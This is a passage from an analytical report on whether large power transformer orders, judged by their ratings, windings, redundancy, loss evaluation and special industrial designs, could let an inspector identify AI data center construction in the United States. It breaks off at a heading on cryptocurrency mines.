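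Impedance is the transformer's own opposition to current, given as a percentage. It determines how much current flows in a short circuit. With an impedance of 9%, a short circuit at the low-side terminals draws up to 11 times the rated current. A higher impedance limits this surge but lets the voltage sag more under load. Impedance doesn't identify the customer, because transformers for power stations and collectors can have the same value. JEA wants 9% for the steam turbine and 18% for the gas turbines at a single plant, while Entergy Arkansas's figures for collectors at most transmission voltages are between 8 and 10%.

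Impedance does help explain why 34.5 kV units rarely get very large. For Entergy Arkansas's biggest recommended collector, with a base rating of 180 MVA and an impedance of 9%, the short-circuit current is

$$I = \frac{S}{\sqrt{3}\,V Z} = \frac{180\ \text{MVA}}{\sqrt{3} \times 34.5\ \text{kV} \times 0.09} \approx 33\ \text{kA}.$$

Entergy Arkansas advises against transformers above 300 MVA because its 34.5 kV circuit breakers can interrupt 40 kA, and a unit one third larger with the same impedance could produce a fault current of 45 kA. The same physics applies to a data center that distributes power at 34.5 kV, so an order for a 750 MVA transformer is unlikely to be for an intake unit, and a gigawatt campus will normally need several smaller ones.

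The insulation level is the peak voltage a winding must survive in a simulated lightning strike. It adds little to what the voltage rating already shows. JEA and Greenville both specify 900 kV for their 230 kV windings. Entergy Arkansas specifies 825 kV for a collector, but the lower figure probably has more to do with the buyer's own standards than with solar power.

### What changes when power flows the other way

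A transformer can carry power in either direction, so collector and intake units might differ only in name. PacifiCorp, a utility in the western United States, is a good test case because its parent company, Berkshire Hathaway Energy, has separate specifications for the two uses. PacifiCorp's *EBU PX-S02 Substation Equipment—Collector Substation Main Power Transformer* (2017) covers wind and solar farms, and Berkshire Hathaway Energy's *EBU PX-S01/S01A Substation Equipment—Power Transformer, All Ratings* (2019) covers other substations.

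| Line | Collector | Other substations |
|---|---|---|
| Service | Step-up | Buyer selects: step-down, grid tie, generator step-up and others |
| Low side | 34.5 kV | 12.5 to 345 kV |
| Windings | Three, with the delta buried | Two, three or autotransformer |
| Overvoltage the core must tolerate, at no load and full load | 115% and 110% | 110% and 105% |
| Operation in parallel with other units | No line for it | Buyer can name the units to match |

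Most of the remaining lines are the same or nearly the same. Both documents list on-load and off-load tap changers and the same insulation levels at each voltage. Some of the differences may also come from the two-year gap between the documents rather than from the transformers' use.

The overvoltage requirement affects the size of the transformer's core. A wind or solar farm may have to raise its voltage above normal to push power out to the grid. A higher voltage means a stronger magnetic field in the core, and past a certain point the steel saturates and the transformer draws excessive current. Both specifications limit the field to 1.9 tesla during overvoltage and 1.7 tesla at normal voltage. To stay within 1.9 tesla at 115% voltage, a collector transformer's core can't exceed 1.9/1.15, or 1.65 tesla, at normal voltage. For the other substations, at 110% voltage, the same calculation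 gives 1.73 tesla, so the 1.7 limit applies. The collector transformer therefore needs a core with a cross-section about 3% larger, and the full-load requirement might add another percent or two.

Someone who had only the shipping weight could not detect a difference that small, especially because makers build so few units to each design. A buyer could also disguise a data center's intake transformer as a wind or solar collector transformer by ordering it with step-up duty and a buried delta winding. The buyer would pay for a little more steel, and the transformer would still work perfectly well for a data center.

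When nobody is trying to deceive, the clearest evidence is a plain description of what the transformer will do. The collector specification describes a step-up transformer that also supplies the farm's own equipment and carries mostly reactive power, which does no useful work, when the generators are idle. JEA wants its units to run in reverse to feed the power station's pumps and motors. Greenville wants an autotransformer for flow from high to low voltage. Someone with the full specification could probably sort most honest orders into load and generation from these descriptions alone. Many public documents give only the rating and the two voltages, and an 84 MVA, 230/34.5 kV unit could be for either load or generation.

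### Data centers that buy step-up units

Excluding all generation equipment would miss some data centers that have their own power stations. *Oracle and OpenAI to Power New Texas Data Center Off the Grid* (ConstructionOwners, October 2025) reported plans for a site in Shackelford County that would run on hundreds of gas generators without a grid connection. A rule based on intake transformers would miss such a site if its power never reaches transmission voltage.

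An off-grid site instead buys transformers to suit the size of its generators. If 400 generators shared 1 GW, each would supply 2.5 MW and need a step-up transformer no bigger than the pad-mounted units outside a data hall. Turbines of around 50 MW might each need a 60 MVA transformer from 13.8 to 34.5 kV. Such an order would be weak evidence of a data center, because a power station that sells to the grid normally steps up to transmission voltage, but a large factory with its own turbines could buy the same thing. Turbines as large as JEA's produce too much current for a 34.5 kV system. A campus that used them would probably raise the voltage to 138 or 230 kV and lower it again near the buildings, so it would buy both step-up and intake units.

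Adding step-up transformers to the rule would catch some of these sites, but also every new gas plant that serves the public. The specification doesn't show which units are going to a campus, and the buyer's name may not either. In Shackelford County, the power company Voltagrid is to build and manage the generators, so it might well order the electrical equipment too.

Grid-connected campuses can also have equipment that resembles a solar farm's. S&P Global (2026) lists large battery projects at xAI's Colossus 1 and 2 data centers and at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Batteries connect through inverters and both absorb and supply power. A battery project that connects at transmission voltage needs a transformer much like a solar farm's collector transformer, so a filter that removes renewable orders would discard this one even though it was for an AI campus.

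### Telling a data center from another load

In the middle estimate for the United States, data centers directly order 21 of 197 GVA a year, or 11%. New power stations, solar and wind farms, and batteries, including those built to supply data centers, account for roughly 70 GVA. If a verifier could correctly identify and exclude all of these generation orders, the data centers' direct share would rise to about 17%. Even if grid autotransformers made up half of the remaining capacity ordered by others, excluding them too would raise the share only to 28%. Much of the rest would be step-down transformers for towns, factories and other ordinary customers.

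Specifications offer little help with these transformers, because all except those for special industrial equipment, such as smelters, work the same for any customer. Middle Tennessee Electric's larger standard unit, at 67.2 MVA, falls between the Indiana and Edsall units in size. At Edsall, identical transformers will serve a data center and its neighbors, so inspecting them could not show which circuits lead to servers. The data center's 176 MW equals about half of the 336 MVA that Dominion plans to install first, and the design leaves room for a fifth transformer and up to sixteen 34.5 kV circuits.

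The equipment's name doesn't show whether it is for a data center either. Mortenson's *Abilene Data Center Development*, a contractor's project page, describes energizing five "main power transformers" at the campus. The campus now has 824 MW of computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026). PacifiCorp, Entergy Arkansas and the Foxtrot diagram all use the same term for collector transformers.

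Comparing an order with the buyer's usual purchases may be more informative than using any fixed list of features. Middle Tennessee Electric's two standard designs have low-side voltages of 26.18 and 13.09 kV, so an order from that utility for several 34.5 kV units would suggest an unusually large new customer. For a utility that already distributes power at 34.5 kV, the same order could be routine. This comparison requires a record of each utility's past orders. Even then, it would only point to a large load, which might be a factory.

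## Redundancy, spare capacity and the price put on losses

Data centers have a reputation for duplicating equipment, so the amount of spare transformer capacity might distinguish them from factories and towns. Measuring it requires both the capacity a site buys and the load it expects, but a transformer maker's order book contains only the capacity.

### Spare transformers at the substation

Engineers use N for the number of units a load needs. If a data center needs ten transformers, N+1 means buying eleven and 2N means buying twenty (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, 2024). *Datacenter Anatomy Part 1*, the source of this example, also describes a 150 MW campus that needs two 80 MVA intake transformers and would buy a third for N+1. All three share the load at about two thirds of their ratings, which exposes early defects and avoids the deterioration of an unused transformer. If one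 fails, the other two carry the whole campus. In a 2N substation, each transformer normally carries at most half its rating.

Redundancy inside the building can differ from redundancy at the grid intake. According to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, the most common standard for large data centers typically calls for N+1 in transformers and generators, but 2N in the battery-backed supplies and the units that distribute power to the racks. Two complete paths to a rack can still start at the same intake transformer. *Data center design considerations*, a guide from the trade magazine Consulting-Specifying Engineer, says a 2N design needs two "substations" for each block of computing equipment, meaning small transformers and switchgear within the building. A verifier who took these for grid substations would expect far too many large transformers.

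Sources disagree on whether data centers buy more redundancy at the substation than other customers. ABB's 2013 paper *Why data center substations require specialized design* argues that they should, because a utility can route power around a failed substation, while most data centers depend on a single one. ABB sells the equipment it recommends, though. A later opinion piece in the trade publication Data Center Dynamics complained that substations serving data centers often lack the redundancy found inside the buildings, partly because utilities don't usually consider these substations critical to the wider grid.

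A Virginia project shows how hard it can be to find spare capacity in a transformer order. Dominion Energy (2022) proposed the Nimbus substation partly to supply the fourth building of a data-center campus. The building needed 90 MVA, and the customer wanted an alternate feed for every building. Dominion planned two 84 MVA transformers. If one were out of service, the other couldn't supply this building without exceeding its rating, let alone the neighbors that Nimbus would also serve. But Nimbus would connect to a 34.5 kV network with four other substations nearby, and some of the backup would presumably come from transformers already installed there, which wouldn't appear in the order for Nimbus.

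### Installed capacity compared with peak load

The capacity ratio is a site's installed MVA divided by its peak load. Edsall, the Virginia substation planned for a data center and its neighbors, would start with four 84 MVA transformers, for a total of 336 MVA. With one out of service, 252 MVA remain. If Dominion lets the peak load grow to that level, the ratio is 336/252, or 1.33.

Compared with the data center's 176 MW alone, however, the ratio is 1.9, because it includes the neighbors' transformer capacity but not their load. This is not 2N redundancy, even though the ratio is close to 2, because with two transformers out the remaining 168 MVA would fall short of the data center's load.

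For $n$ identical transformers of which one is a spare, the ratio at full load is

$$\frac{n}{n-1}.$$

This gives a ratio of 2 for two units, 1.5 for three and 1.09 for twelve. A ratio of 2 could therefore mean a 2N site of any size or a small substation with one spare. The twelve-unit site's ratio is lower than the 1.11 to 1.15 that Entergy Arkansas recommends for solar farms, even though that site can keep running if one transformer fails and a solar farm with one main transformer can't.

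| Site | Transformers | Peak load or output (MW) | Ratio | Capacity with one unit out (MVA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edsall, counting only the data center's load | 4 × 84 MVA | 176 | 1.9 | 252 |
| 150 MW campus, N+1 | 3 × 80 MVA | 150 | 1.6 | 160 |
| 150 MW campus, no spare | 2 × 80 MVA | 150 | 1.07 | 80 |
| Foxtrot Solar | 1 × 180 MVA | 100 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Entergy Arkansas's 100 MW solar design | 1 × 115 MVA | 100 | 1.15 | 0 |

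The last column separates the solar farms from the data centers better than the ratio does. A solar farm can often run on a single main transformer because, if it fails, the farm loses only electricity sales. Larger farms need several for capacity, not necessarily as spares.

Other large loads also have reasons to buy spares. A semiconductor factory can lose the wafers in process when its power fails, and the molten metal in an aluminum smelter starts to freeze within hours. Utilities also commonly plan substations to keep working after the loss of one transformer. At Nimbus, Dominion objected to using existing substations partly because their transformers would overload under its contingency plans. Redundancy therefore mostly helps distinguish data centers from solar and wind farms, many of which the specification had already excluded.

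A ratio can also be high because a site built its substation before it needed the capacity. ABB's *A leap in reliability*, from around 2012, describes a 40 MW data center that grows in steps of 10 or 20 MW. The usual practice was to build the whole substation at the start, because expanding it later meant shutting it down. With 10 MW of computing running, such a site would have a ratio of about 4 even if it had no spare transformer.

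The same uncertainty affects estimates of computing capacity. Salas O'Brien describes its Indiana substation, with twelve 56 MVA transformers, as having "Nx2 reliability". This may mean that half the transformers are spares, or only that each transformer has two feeders. The site can support a load of 336 MVA if half the transformers are spares and 616 MVA if only one is. The missing figure is the peak load, which is in the customer's application to the utility.

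### Batches of identical transformers

The Indiana order was for twelve identical transformers, roughly nine times the U.S. Department of Energy's average of about 1.3 units per design. A buyer who orders a batch pays for the design once and can swap units or share a spare. Twelve units for one address also mean that the site has a very large load or power source.

We can infer much less from a batch order without the address. Middle Tennessee Electric invited bids in September 2025 for six to nine transformers of its two standard designs, with two or three to arrive each year from 2029 to 2031. Dominion chose 84 MVA units for both Edsall and Nimbus, which suggests that 84 MVA is a standard size for the utility. If Dominion ordered twelve, they could be for one enormous campus or for six substations like Nimbus. Solar developers may also buy in batches, since the stock design on Nathan's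 Foxtrot diagram is probably one of several.

Delivery schedules help distinguish a utility's bulk purchase from an order for a data center campus. The utility's transformers are delivered to several sites over several years, while most of the campus's go to one site within a short time. Meta's own substations in Louisiana, estimated at 3,000 MVA, would need 36 transformers of 84 MVA each, an order that is hard to mistake for routine replacement. But a developer facing long waits has a strong reason to split such an order among several manufacturers, each of which would see only an ordinary batch.

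### What the buyer will pay to avoid losses

A less obvious clue is how the buyer compares bids. Every transformer wastes some power as heat, in two main ways. The no-load loss comes from magnetizing the core and continues whenever the transformer is connected, even if it delivers nothing. The load loss comes mostly from the resistance of the windings and grows with the square of the current. More or better steel reduces the first, and more copper reduces the second, so the buyer has to tell makers what each is worth. The usual method is to choose the bid with the lowest value of

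$$\text{price} + A \times \text{no-load loss} + B \times \text{load loss at full load},$$

where $A$ and $B$ are in dollars per kilowatt.

The *Guide for the Evaluation of Large Power Transformer Losses*, from the Rural Utilities Service, a U.S. agency that lends to rural utilities, compares two bids for a 50 MVA transformer. It sets $A$ at $2,450 per kW of no-load loss and $B$ at $1,304 per kW of load loss, and adds a small charge for the power used by cooling fans. The first bid is $424,500, with no-load losses of 59 kW and load losses of 224 kW. The second is $436,000, with losses of 53 and 218 kW. With losses included, the first bid costs $862,658 and the second $852,012, so the second is cheaper overall despite its higher purchase price.

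$B$ depends on how hard the buyer expects the transformer to work. If $x$ is the load as a fraction of the rating, the load loss at any moment is $x^2$ times its full-load value. A buyer who counts only the cost of energy, at a constant price, should therefore set

$$\frac{B}{A} = \text{average of } x^2.$$

If a transformer loses 400 kW at full load, a data center that loads it steadily to 80% wastes 0.64 × 400, or 256 kW. A solar farm that runs at full output a quarter of the time and is otherwise idle wastes an average of 100 kW. The data center's $B/A$ should be 0.64 and the solar farm's 0.25.

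An outsider who saw both values might thus learn what kind of load the buyer expects. IEEE's *Guide for Loss Evaluation of Distribution and Power Transformers and Reactors* (2025), from the main professional body for electrical engineers, uses the loading pattern as one input to the calculation. A loss clause alone doesn't point to a data center, though, because PacifiCorp's specification for wind and solar collector transformers also cites the IEEE guide.

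Redundancy can reduce the load loss of a data center transformer to the solar farm's 100 kW. At a fully loaded 2N site, each transformer runs at 50% load, so its load loss is 0.25 × 400 kW, or 100 kW.

Real sites differ from these idealized ones. *Transforming revenue*, a 2015 article for ABB by Rohan and Kalliomaa, puts the average output of a solar farm at no more than 20 to 30% of its peak. Its example plant produces nothing for 4,205 hours a year and more than 80% of its peak for only 701. Taking the middle of each output band gives an average load loss of about 56 kW. For data centers, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that cloud sites use 50 to 60% of their power capacity on average, and AI training sites more than 80%. The table applies 55% and 80% to the same 400 kW transformer, and assumes a steady load and just enough transformers at each site, plus its spares.

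| Site | Load on each transformer | Average load loss (kW) |
|---|---|---|
| AI training, no spare | 80% | 256 |
| AI training, three units where two would do | 53% | 114 |
| AI training, 2N | 40% | 64 |
| Cloud, no spare | 55% | 121 |
| Cloud, three units where two would do | 37% | 54 |
| Cloud, 2N | 28% | 30 |
| Solar farm, ABB's example | Varies | 56 |

Only an AI site without spares can be told apart from the others. An AI site with one spare for every two working units looks like a cloud site with no spares, and a cloud site with one spare for every two looks like a solar farm.

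Accounting methods make the clue even less reliable. In the Rural Utilities Service's sample clause, $B/A$ is 0.53, which would mean a steady load of 73% on the energy-only formula. But the agency also charges for the power stations and lines needed to supply the losses at peak hours, which raises $B$ for a transformer that is heavily loaded only at those hours. With the guide's example prices and its 47% load factor (average load divided by peak load), a town's substation that peaks at its full rating would have a $B/A$ of about 0.45, instead of 0.27 on energy alone. A data center that runs its transformers steadily at two thirds of their rating would have 0.44 on either method.

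Someone trying to hide a data center could also write a solar farm's loss values into the tender at little cost. Suppose this led the buyer to choose a transformer with 20 kW more load loss at full load. At 80% loading and 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra loss would cost about $6,700 a year, while electricity for a 60 MW load would cost more than $30 million a year.

### Do AI training sites accept less redundancy?

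A training run can save its progress and restart after an interruption, while a bank's website has to stay online. AI sites might therefore skip some of the backup that cloud customers demand. Microsoft did this at Fairwater, its AI data center near Atlanta. According to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), highly reliable grid power let the company omit on-site generation, battery-backed supplies and dual power paths for its AI chips. The company says the site can achieve 99.99% availability, which allows about 53 minutes of downtime a year.

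The savings from this are large. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* (2026) estimates that the site has 636 MW of computing equipment. Backing that up with 3 MW generators, a common size, would take 212 of them, not counting those needed for cooling.

But everything Microsoft names is on the campus side of the intake transformers. Generators and batteries protect against grid outages that usually last minutes or hours, while a spare intake transformer protects against losing part of the site until a replacement arrives, which could take years. A site without generators relies more heavily on the grid, so its operator may want a spare transformer more than the operator of a cloud site does.

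The cost of idle chips supports this too. Epoch AI puts Fairwater's capital cost at $24.1 billion, or almost $700,000 an hour when spread over four years. If one failed transformer idled a tenth of the site, the loss would be around $69,000 an hour. At $25,000 per MVA, five times the Indian contract price, an 84 MVA spare costs $2.1 million, excluding installation, and would pay for itself by avoiding about 30 hours of that outage. The Abilene campus, for example, has an in-service spare.

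Evidence from the wider industry also suggests that few AI sites will give up redundancy altogether. Lawrence (2026), in *Resiliency will be re-examined, but few will compromise*, concedes that resilience has not been a high priority in the race to train the best models, but expects most builders to keep it because computing equipment costs so much more than its power supply and most sites will need to handle mixed workloads. He cites Applied Digital, now an AI data-center provider, which lost more than $60 million in production to an early 2024 outage at cryptocurrency sites without redundant power. Lawrence works for the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers for reliability and so has an interest in this conclusion, but he also reports that the institute knows of very large AI facilities under construction that make no compromise on resilience.

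The institute's survey data support the same conclusion, but more weakly. In Uptime Institute's *AI Training and Infrastructure Survey 2025* (2025), about half of 69 respondents apparently described their training infrastructure as fully fault tolerant. Respondents could choose several levels, and only 7% of the operators in the survey were cloud or hosting providers, so the result is weak evidence about the largest clusters. Uptime Institute's *No single hosting model dominates AI training* (2026) found that operators train in several types of facility and that resilience is one reason for their choice.

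If some AI sites do drop their spare intake transformers, their capacity ratio will fall but the value they put on load losses should rise. A 150 MW campus with two 80 MVA units instead of three has a ratio of 1.07, so it no longer looks like a customer who fears outages. Each transformer carries more load, however, so an honest buyer should set a higher $B$, and the loss clause becomes more informative. An inspector who doesn't know which design a developer chose can't set a threshold for either number that would catch both kinds of site.

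## HVDC links, smelters, furnaces and electrolyzers: which orders can be ruled out

The large transformers that feed high-voltage direct current (HVDC) links, aluminum smelters and electric arc furnaces have designs that no data center could use at its grid intake. Their specifications contain requirements that ordinary transformers don't have, so an inspector can rule out these orders from those requirements alone. But many industrial sites also buy ordinary transformers, and sometimes those are the only large ones they buy.

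### HVDC converter transformers

An HVDC link carries power as direct current, usually over a long distance or through a submarine cable, with a converter station at each end. The most powerful links use thyristors, a type of electronic switch. Six sets of thyristors form a bridge that turns three-phase alternating current into direct current with six pulses per cycle. Stations usually put two bridges in series and feed one from a wye transformer winding and the other from a delta winding. This puts the two supplies 30 degrees out of phase, which gives 12 pulses per cycle and cancels the largest harmonics, distortions at five and seven times the grid's frequency, before they reach the grid.

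Because the bridges are in series, their voltages add up. The transformer's converter-side winding, called the valve winding, can therefore carry a steady direct voltage of hundreds of kilovolts to ground on top of its alternating voltage. Unlike alternating voltage, direct voltage stresses the solid insulation more than the oil (Czernorucki, Salles and colleagues, 2022, *Comprehensive Overview on HVDC Converter Transformer Design*). Temperature and moisture also matter far more under direct voltage. Makers therefore have to design the insulation differently and prove it with tests that an ordinary transformer doesn't need. One test applies a high direct voltage for a long time. Another suddenly reverses the polarity, because a thyristor link changes the direction of power by swapping the polarity of the line.

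Two more lines in the specification are distinctive. The tap range often exceeds 30%, although the grid voltage varies by only 5 to 10%. The buyer must also list the harmonics in the current, because they cause eddy losses in the windings that grow with the square of both current and frequency. A fifth harmonic at 20% of the rated current causes as much eddy loss as the full rated current at grid frequency ($0.2^2 \times 5^2 = 1$).

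The transformers for China's 12 GW link from Changji to Guquan are an extreme example of units too large to be mistaken for data center equipment. According to Reinhausen's *The most powerful transformers in the world*, each of the 1,100 kV single-phase units at Guquan has a capacity of 587.1 MVA, is 37.5 meters long and weighs 909 metric tons in operation.

Newer links use voltage-source converters, whose transistors can switch off as well as on. Only some of these links can do without special transformers, although Alstom (2015), which makes both older and newer types, advertised that they "can use ordinary transformers" that any of its power transformer factories could build. The International Electrotechnical Commission's *High-voltage direct current (HVDC) power transmission using voltage sourced converters (VSC)* (2022) lists direct-voltage stress for two layouts, the bipole and the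 asymmetrical monopole. In the remaining basic layout, the symmetrical monopole, the two conductors have equal and opposite voltages, and the transformer may need no special insulation. It doesn't need a tap changer either.

An inspector who searched only for the special tests would miss these units but could still recognize them by their voltages. Such a converter's peak voltage on each phase generally can't exceed half the voltage between the link's two conductors. For a ±320 kV link, this allows up to about 390 kV between phases, and a converter designed to run much below its limit would waste capacity. The transformer would therefore appear to connect two transmission voltages rather than step down to 34.5 kV.

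### Rectifier transformers

An aluminum smelter passes direct current through hundreds of cells, or pots, connected in series. At the Sohar smelter in Oman, 360 pots share 1,650 volts, or less than 5 volts each (Wiestner, 2008, *Sohar Aluminium*). The smelter's transformers must therefore supply an enormous current at a very low output voltage.

A transformer at the ALUAR smelter in Argentina is rated at 150 MVA and steps 132 kV down to 1.33 kV to supply 80,000 amperes of direct current, according to GE Vernova's *Power Transformers for Industrial Applications* (2025). Its alternating current at 1.33 kV is about 65,000 amperes, while an intake transformer of the same rating would deliver 2,500 amperes at 34.5 kV. Because of the higher current, the smelter unit needs heavy busbars, special bushings and shielding that keeps stray magnetic fields from overheating the tank.

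Smelter rectifiers also produce harmonics, so smelters use the same combination of wye and delta windings as HVDC stations and add further phase shifts. *Workhorses of industry*, by Collier, Greve and Veldurthi, describes a typical potline as having five 12-pulse units, each with its windings shifted by a further 6 degrees, which together give 60 pulses per cycle. An order for five transformers that differ only in their phase shifts is therefore almost certainly for a smelter or something similar.

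Smelters also need an unusually wide voltage range because operators start a potline from zero volts. The ten regulating transformers at the Ma'aden smelter in Saudi Arabia have 107 tap positions each, while Entergy Arkansas specifies 32 steps for a solar or wind collector transformer.

The regulating transformer creates a possible loophole. Above about 160 MVA, transport limits normally force makers to put the regulating transformer and the rectifier transformer in separate tanks. GE Vernova offers regulating transformers with output in the 36 kV class, which includes 34.5 kV. A buyer could in principle order only the regulating transformer, leave it on one tap, and use it to supply a data center. This would be an expensive way to hide a data center's order, but an inspector should still check for the matching rectifier transformer before ruling the order out.

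Plants that make chlorine, copper or zinc use smaller versions, which GE Vernova lists at 10 to 60 MVA with outputs of 100 to 450 volts. Hydrogen electrolyzers, like chlorine plants, pass direct current through a liquid, and they need the same kind of transformer.

### Arc-furnace transformers

An electric arc furnace melts scrap or iron with arcs from graphite electrodes. Scrap falling against the electrodes can short-circuit the transformer many times in one melt, so the windings need strong bracing to survive the forces. The output voltage also has to vary widely because melting and refining require different arcs.

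Ratings reach well into the range of large power transformers. GE Vernova's *Power Transformers up to 300 MVA* (2025) lists ratings of 10 to 300 MVA and describes output currents above 100,000 amperes as common. Hitachi Energy supplied a 200 MVA unit to a Baosteel steelworks in Zhanjiang, China, along with a 40 MVA unit for refining the molten steel. A 200 MVA unit delivering 100,000 amperes would do so at about 1,150 volts, far too low to distribute power around a campus.

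### Which standards apply

In an honest order, the quickest check is which standard the specification cites.

| Transformer | Main standards | Real unit | Rating | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HVDC converter | IEC/IEEE 60076-57-129 (2017) | Guquan, China | 587.1 MVA, single-phase | For 1,100 kV direct current |
| Rectifier | IEC 61378-1 (2011), IEEE C57.18.10 (2021) | ALUAR, Argentina | 150 MVA | 1.33 kV, for 80,000 A direct current |
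| Arc furnace | IEEE C57.17 (2012) | Baosteel Zhanjiang, China | 200 MVA | Not given |

The HVDC standard, IEC/IEEE's *Power transformers* (2017), replaced separate IEC and IEEE documents, and a second edition is in development. It does not cover industrial units, which fall under IEC's *Converter transformers* (2011) and C57.18.10, listed as active by IEEE (2021). The furnace transformer standard, C57.17 (IEEE, 2013), has been inactive since March 2023, and IEEE approved a project to revise it that June. A new furnace order might therefore cite an inactive standard or only the maker's own design rules.

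The ordinary American standard for power transformers, C57.12.10, excludes rectifier and arc-furnace units (IEEE, 2018). But the HVDC standard applies C57.12.10's requirements wherever it has no rule of its own, so the specification for an HVDC unit may cite both. An inspector should look for a special standard instead of treating an ordinary one as proof of an ordinary transformer. Because a citation is also easy to fake, the test list and the output voltage are better evidence. They describe what the maker has to build.

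### Plants that buy ordinary transformers first

A plant that uses rectifier transformers may also order ordinary ones, so recognizing the rectifier transformers doesn't rule out all of its orders. A smelter can convert its power in one stage or two. The Ma'aden and Sohar smelters use one stage, with the conversion units connected directly to the 230 or 220 kV supply. Nearly all the transformer capacity they buy is therefore recognizable, and the rest is ordinary transformers for fans, cranes and other equipment.

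The ISAL smelter in Iceland used two transformer stages for its third potline. ABB's technical journal, ABB Review (1998), describes three single-phase transformers that step 220 kV down to 33 kV, with a fourth on standby. The 33 kV system then feeds the rectifier transformers and the plant's other loads. At about 14 megawatt-hours per metric ton of aluminum, the potline's 62,000 tons a year would take roughly 100 MW. The first stage's rating, voltages and redundancy would suit a 100 MW data center just as well. The price the buyer puts on losses wouldn't distinguish the two either, because a smelter's load is at least as steady as an AI training site's.

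Size probably explains much of the difference between these smelters. Each Ma'aden potline uses 420,000 amperes at 1,750 volts, or 735 MW. Supplying that much power at 33 kV would require almost 13,000 amperes, several times what one set of medium-voltage equipment normally carries. The biggest smelters therefore have good reason to skip the intermediate voltage, which makes their orders easy to rule out. Orders from smaller smelters are more likely to resemble a data center's.

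Electrolyzer plants are harder to recognize because they can divide their load among many small units. A hypothetical 200 MW hydrogen plant on a 230 kV line might have twenty 10 MW electrolyzers. If the developer wanted to keep the whole plant supplied after losing one intake transformer, four 84 MVA units would be enough, since three can carry 252 MVA. Dominion plans the same set of transformers for Edsall, which will supply a data center.

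| | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 4 | 20 |
| Rating of each | 84 MVA | 12 MVA |
| Voltages | 230/34.5 kV | 34.5/0.5 kV |
| Total capacity | 336 MVA | 240 MVA |
| Windings | Ordinary | Wye and delta outputs, with phase shifts between units |
| Above a 60 MVA cutoff? | Yes | No |

All the evidence that this is an electrolyzer plant is in the second column. An inspector who monitors only large power transformers would see the four intake units but none of the rectifier transformers, which are smaller and may come from a different maker. The rectifier transformers probably also have a shorter lead time, so the developer might not order them until a year or more after the intake transformers.

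The first-stage specification might mention harmonics, but this would be weak evidence. Filters on the medium-voltage side can remove much of the distortion before it reaches the intake transformers, and ISAL has such filters at 33 kV. Data centers also contain many rectifiers, because chips run on direct current.

Steelworks can also step power down in two stages. Nippon Steel's Yawata works in Japan is getting what the furnace maker Tenova calls the world's most powerful arc furnace, which will melt 340 tons at a time. Windkraft-Journal, a German energy news site, reports that GE Vernova will supply two 33 kV feed systems and two 33 kV transformers of 180 MVA each. The combined 360 MVA is far more than a 33 kV public line could deliver, so the works presumably steps its power down from a transmission voltage first, which ordinary transformers can do.

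The second stage is still useful if an inspector can match orders by address. If a site has ordered intake transformers and enough rectifier transformers to use most of the intake capacity, little power is left for a data center. A missing second-stage order is much weaker evidence, because the buyer may not have placed it yet.

### Chip fabs, battery factories and oil and gas sites

Some industrial sites have no second stage that would identify them. A large semiconductor factory, or fab, can draw more than 100 MW day and night for process tools, vacuum pumps and clean-room air. Like a data center, it distributes this power at medium voltage to many small transformers, and it has similar reasons to pay for spare capacity. A battery factory uses much of its power for drying ovens and dry rooms. Each cell's first charge takes direct current, but the chargers are small and run from ordinary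 low-voltage supplies.

Oil and gas sites are a mixed case. An electrified oil field spreads its load over many pumps and resembles the ordinary customers of a utility substation. A gas-liquefaction plant with electric compressor motors has a few very large loads, and IEC's standard for industrial converter transformers covers the drives that control such motors. A 40 MW compressor with an electronic drive might need a special transformer of about 50 MVA, but that unit would again be in the second stage and below the 60 MVA cutoff. The plant's intake transformers would be ordinary.

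The transformer order alone probably can't distinguish these sites from data centers. If they added 2 GW a year in the United States and bought 1.5 MVA of intake transformers per megawatt, they would order 3 GVA a year, about one seventh of what data centers order directly in the middle estimate. These orders would produce fairly few false positives, but they would be among the hardest to remove.

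### How much demand this removes

The share of HVDC and industrial units is hard to estimate from manufacturers' order books. *Hitachi's Cash Cow* (Kurasawa, 2026) calls Hitachi Energy the market leader in HVDC, but the company's reported backlog includes much besides transformers. A rough estimate has to start from the projects instead.

The Changji–Guquan link gives a ratio of transformer capacity to link capacity for HVDC. Siemens supplied 28 transformers for one end, and ABB's *Type-tested and ready to go!* describes 28 for the other. If all 56 have about the same rating, they total 33 GVA, or 2.7 MVA for each megawatt the link can carry, including spares. The table applies this ratio to 0.5, 1.5 and 3 GW of new US links a year, which are guesses at a long-run average.

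For smelters, the table assumes one project of Ma'aden's size every 20, 10 or 5 years. Each would need about 4 GVA, counting the regulating and rectifier transformers separately. The last new US smelter opened in 1980, so even the low figure could be too high. For furnaces, the table assumes two, five or ten 150 MVA units a year, including replacements. Electrolyzers add almost nothing, because their special transformers are mostly too small to count.

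| Orders that can be ruled out (GVA a year) | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| HVDC links | 1.4 | 4.1 | 8.2 |
| Smelters | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Arc furnaces | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| **Total** | **1.9** | **5.3** | **10.5** |
| **Share of 197 GVA** | **1%** | **3%** | **5%** |

Removing 3% of US demand barely changes the data centers' direct share, which stays at about 11%. The exclusion helps a little more after an inspector has removed generation orders and grid autotransformers. In the earlier example, data centers then made up 28% of what remained, and removing another 5.3 GVA raises their share to 31%.

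I trust the conclusion that the US share is small more than any number in the table, because every input except the HVDC ratio is an assumption. HVDC orders are also very uneven. At the same ratio, one 5 GW link would need about 14 GVA of transformers, more than the table's high total for a whole year.

Excluding these orders would remove much more in China, which smelts more than half of the world's aluminum and has built many of the largest HVDC links. The transformers for the Changji–Guquan link alone exceed the middle estimate of what US data centers order directly each year, 21 GVA.

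## Telling AI from cloud computing and cryptocurrency mining

Even if an inspector knows, perhaps from the delivery address, that an order of intake transformers is for a computing site, the site could be an AI cluster, an ordinary cloud data center, a cryptocurrency mine or some mixture. All of them step transmission voltage down to medium voltage and spread the power among many small transformers, so the inspector can't tell them apart by the ratings, voltages or windings. Evidence of AI has to come from how the site will use its power, how much it will use, or what else its owner buys.

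### Cryptocurrency mines

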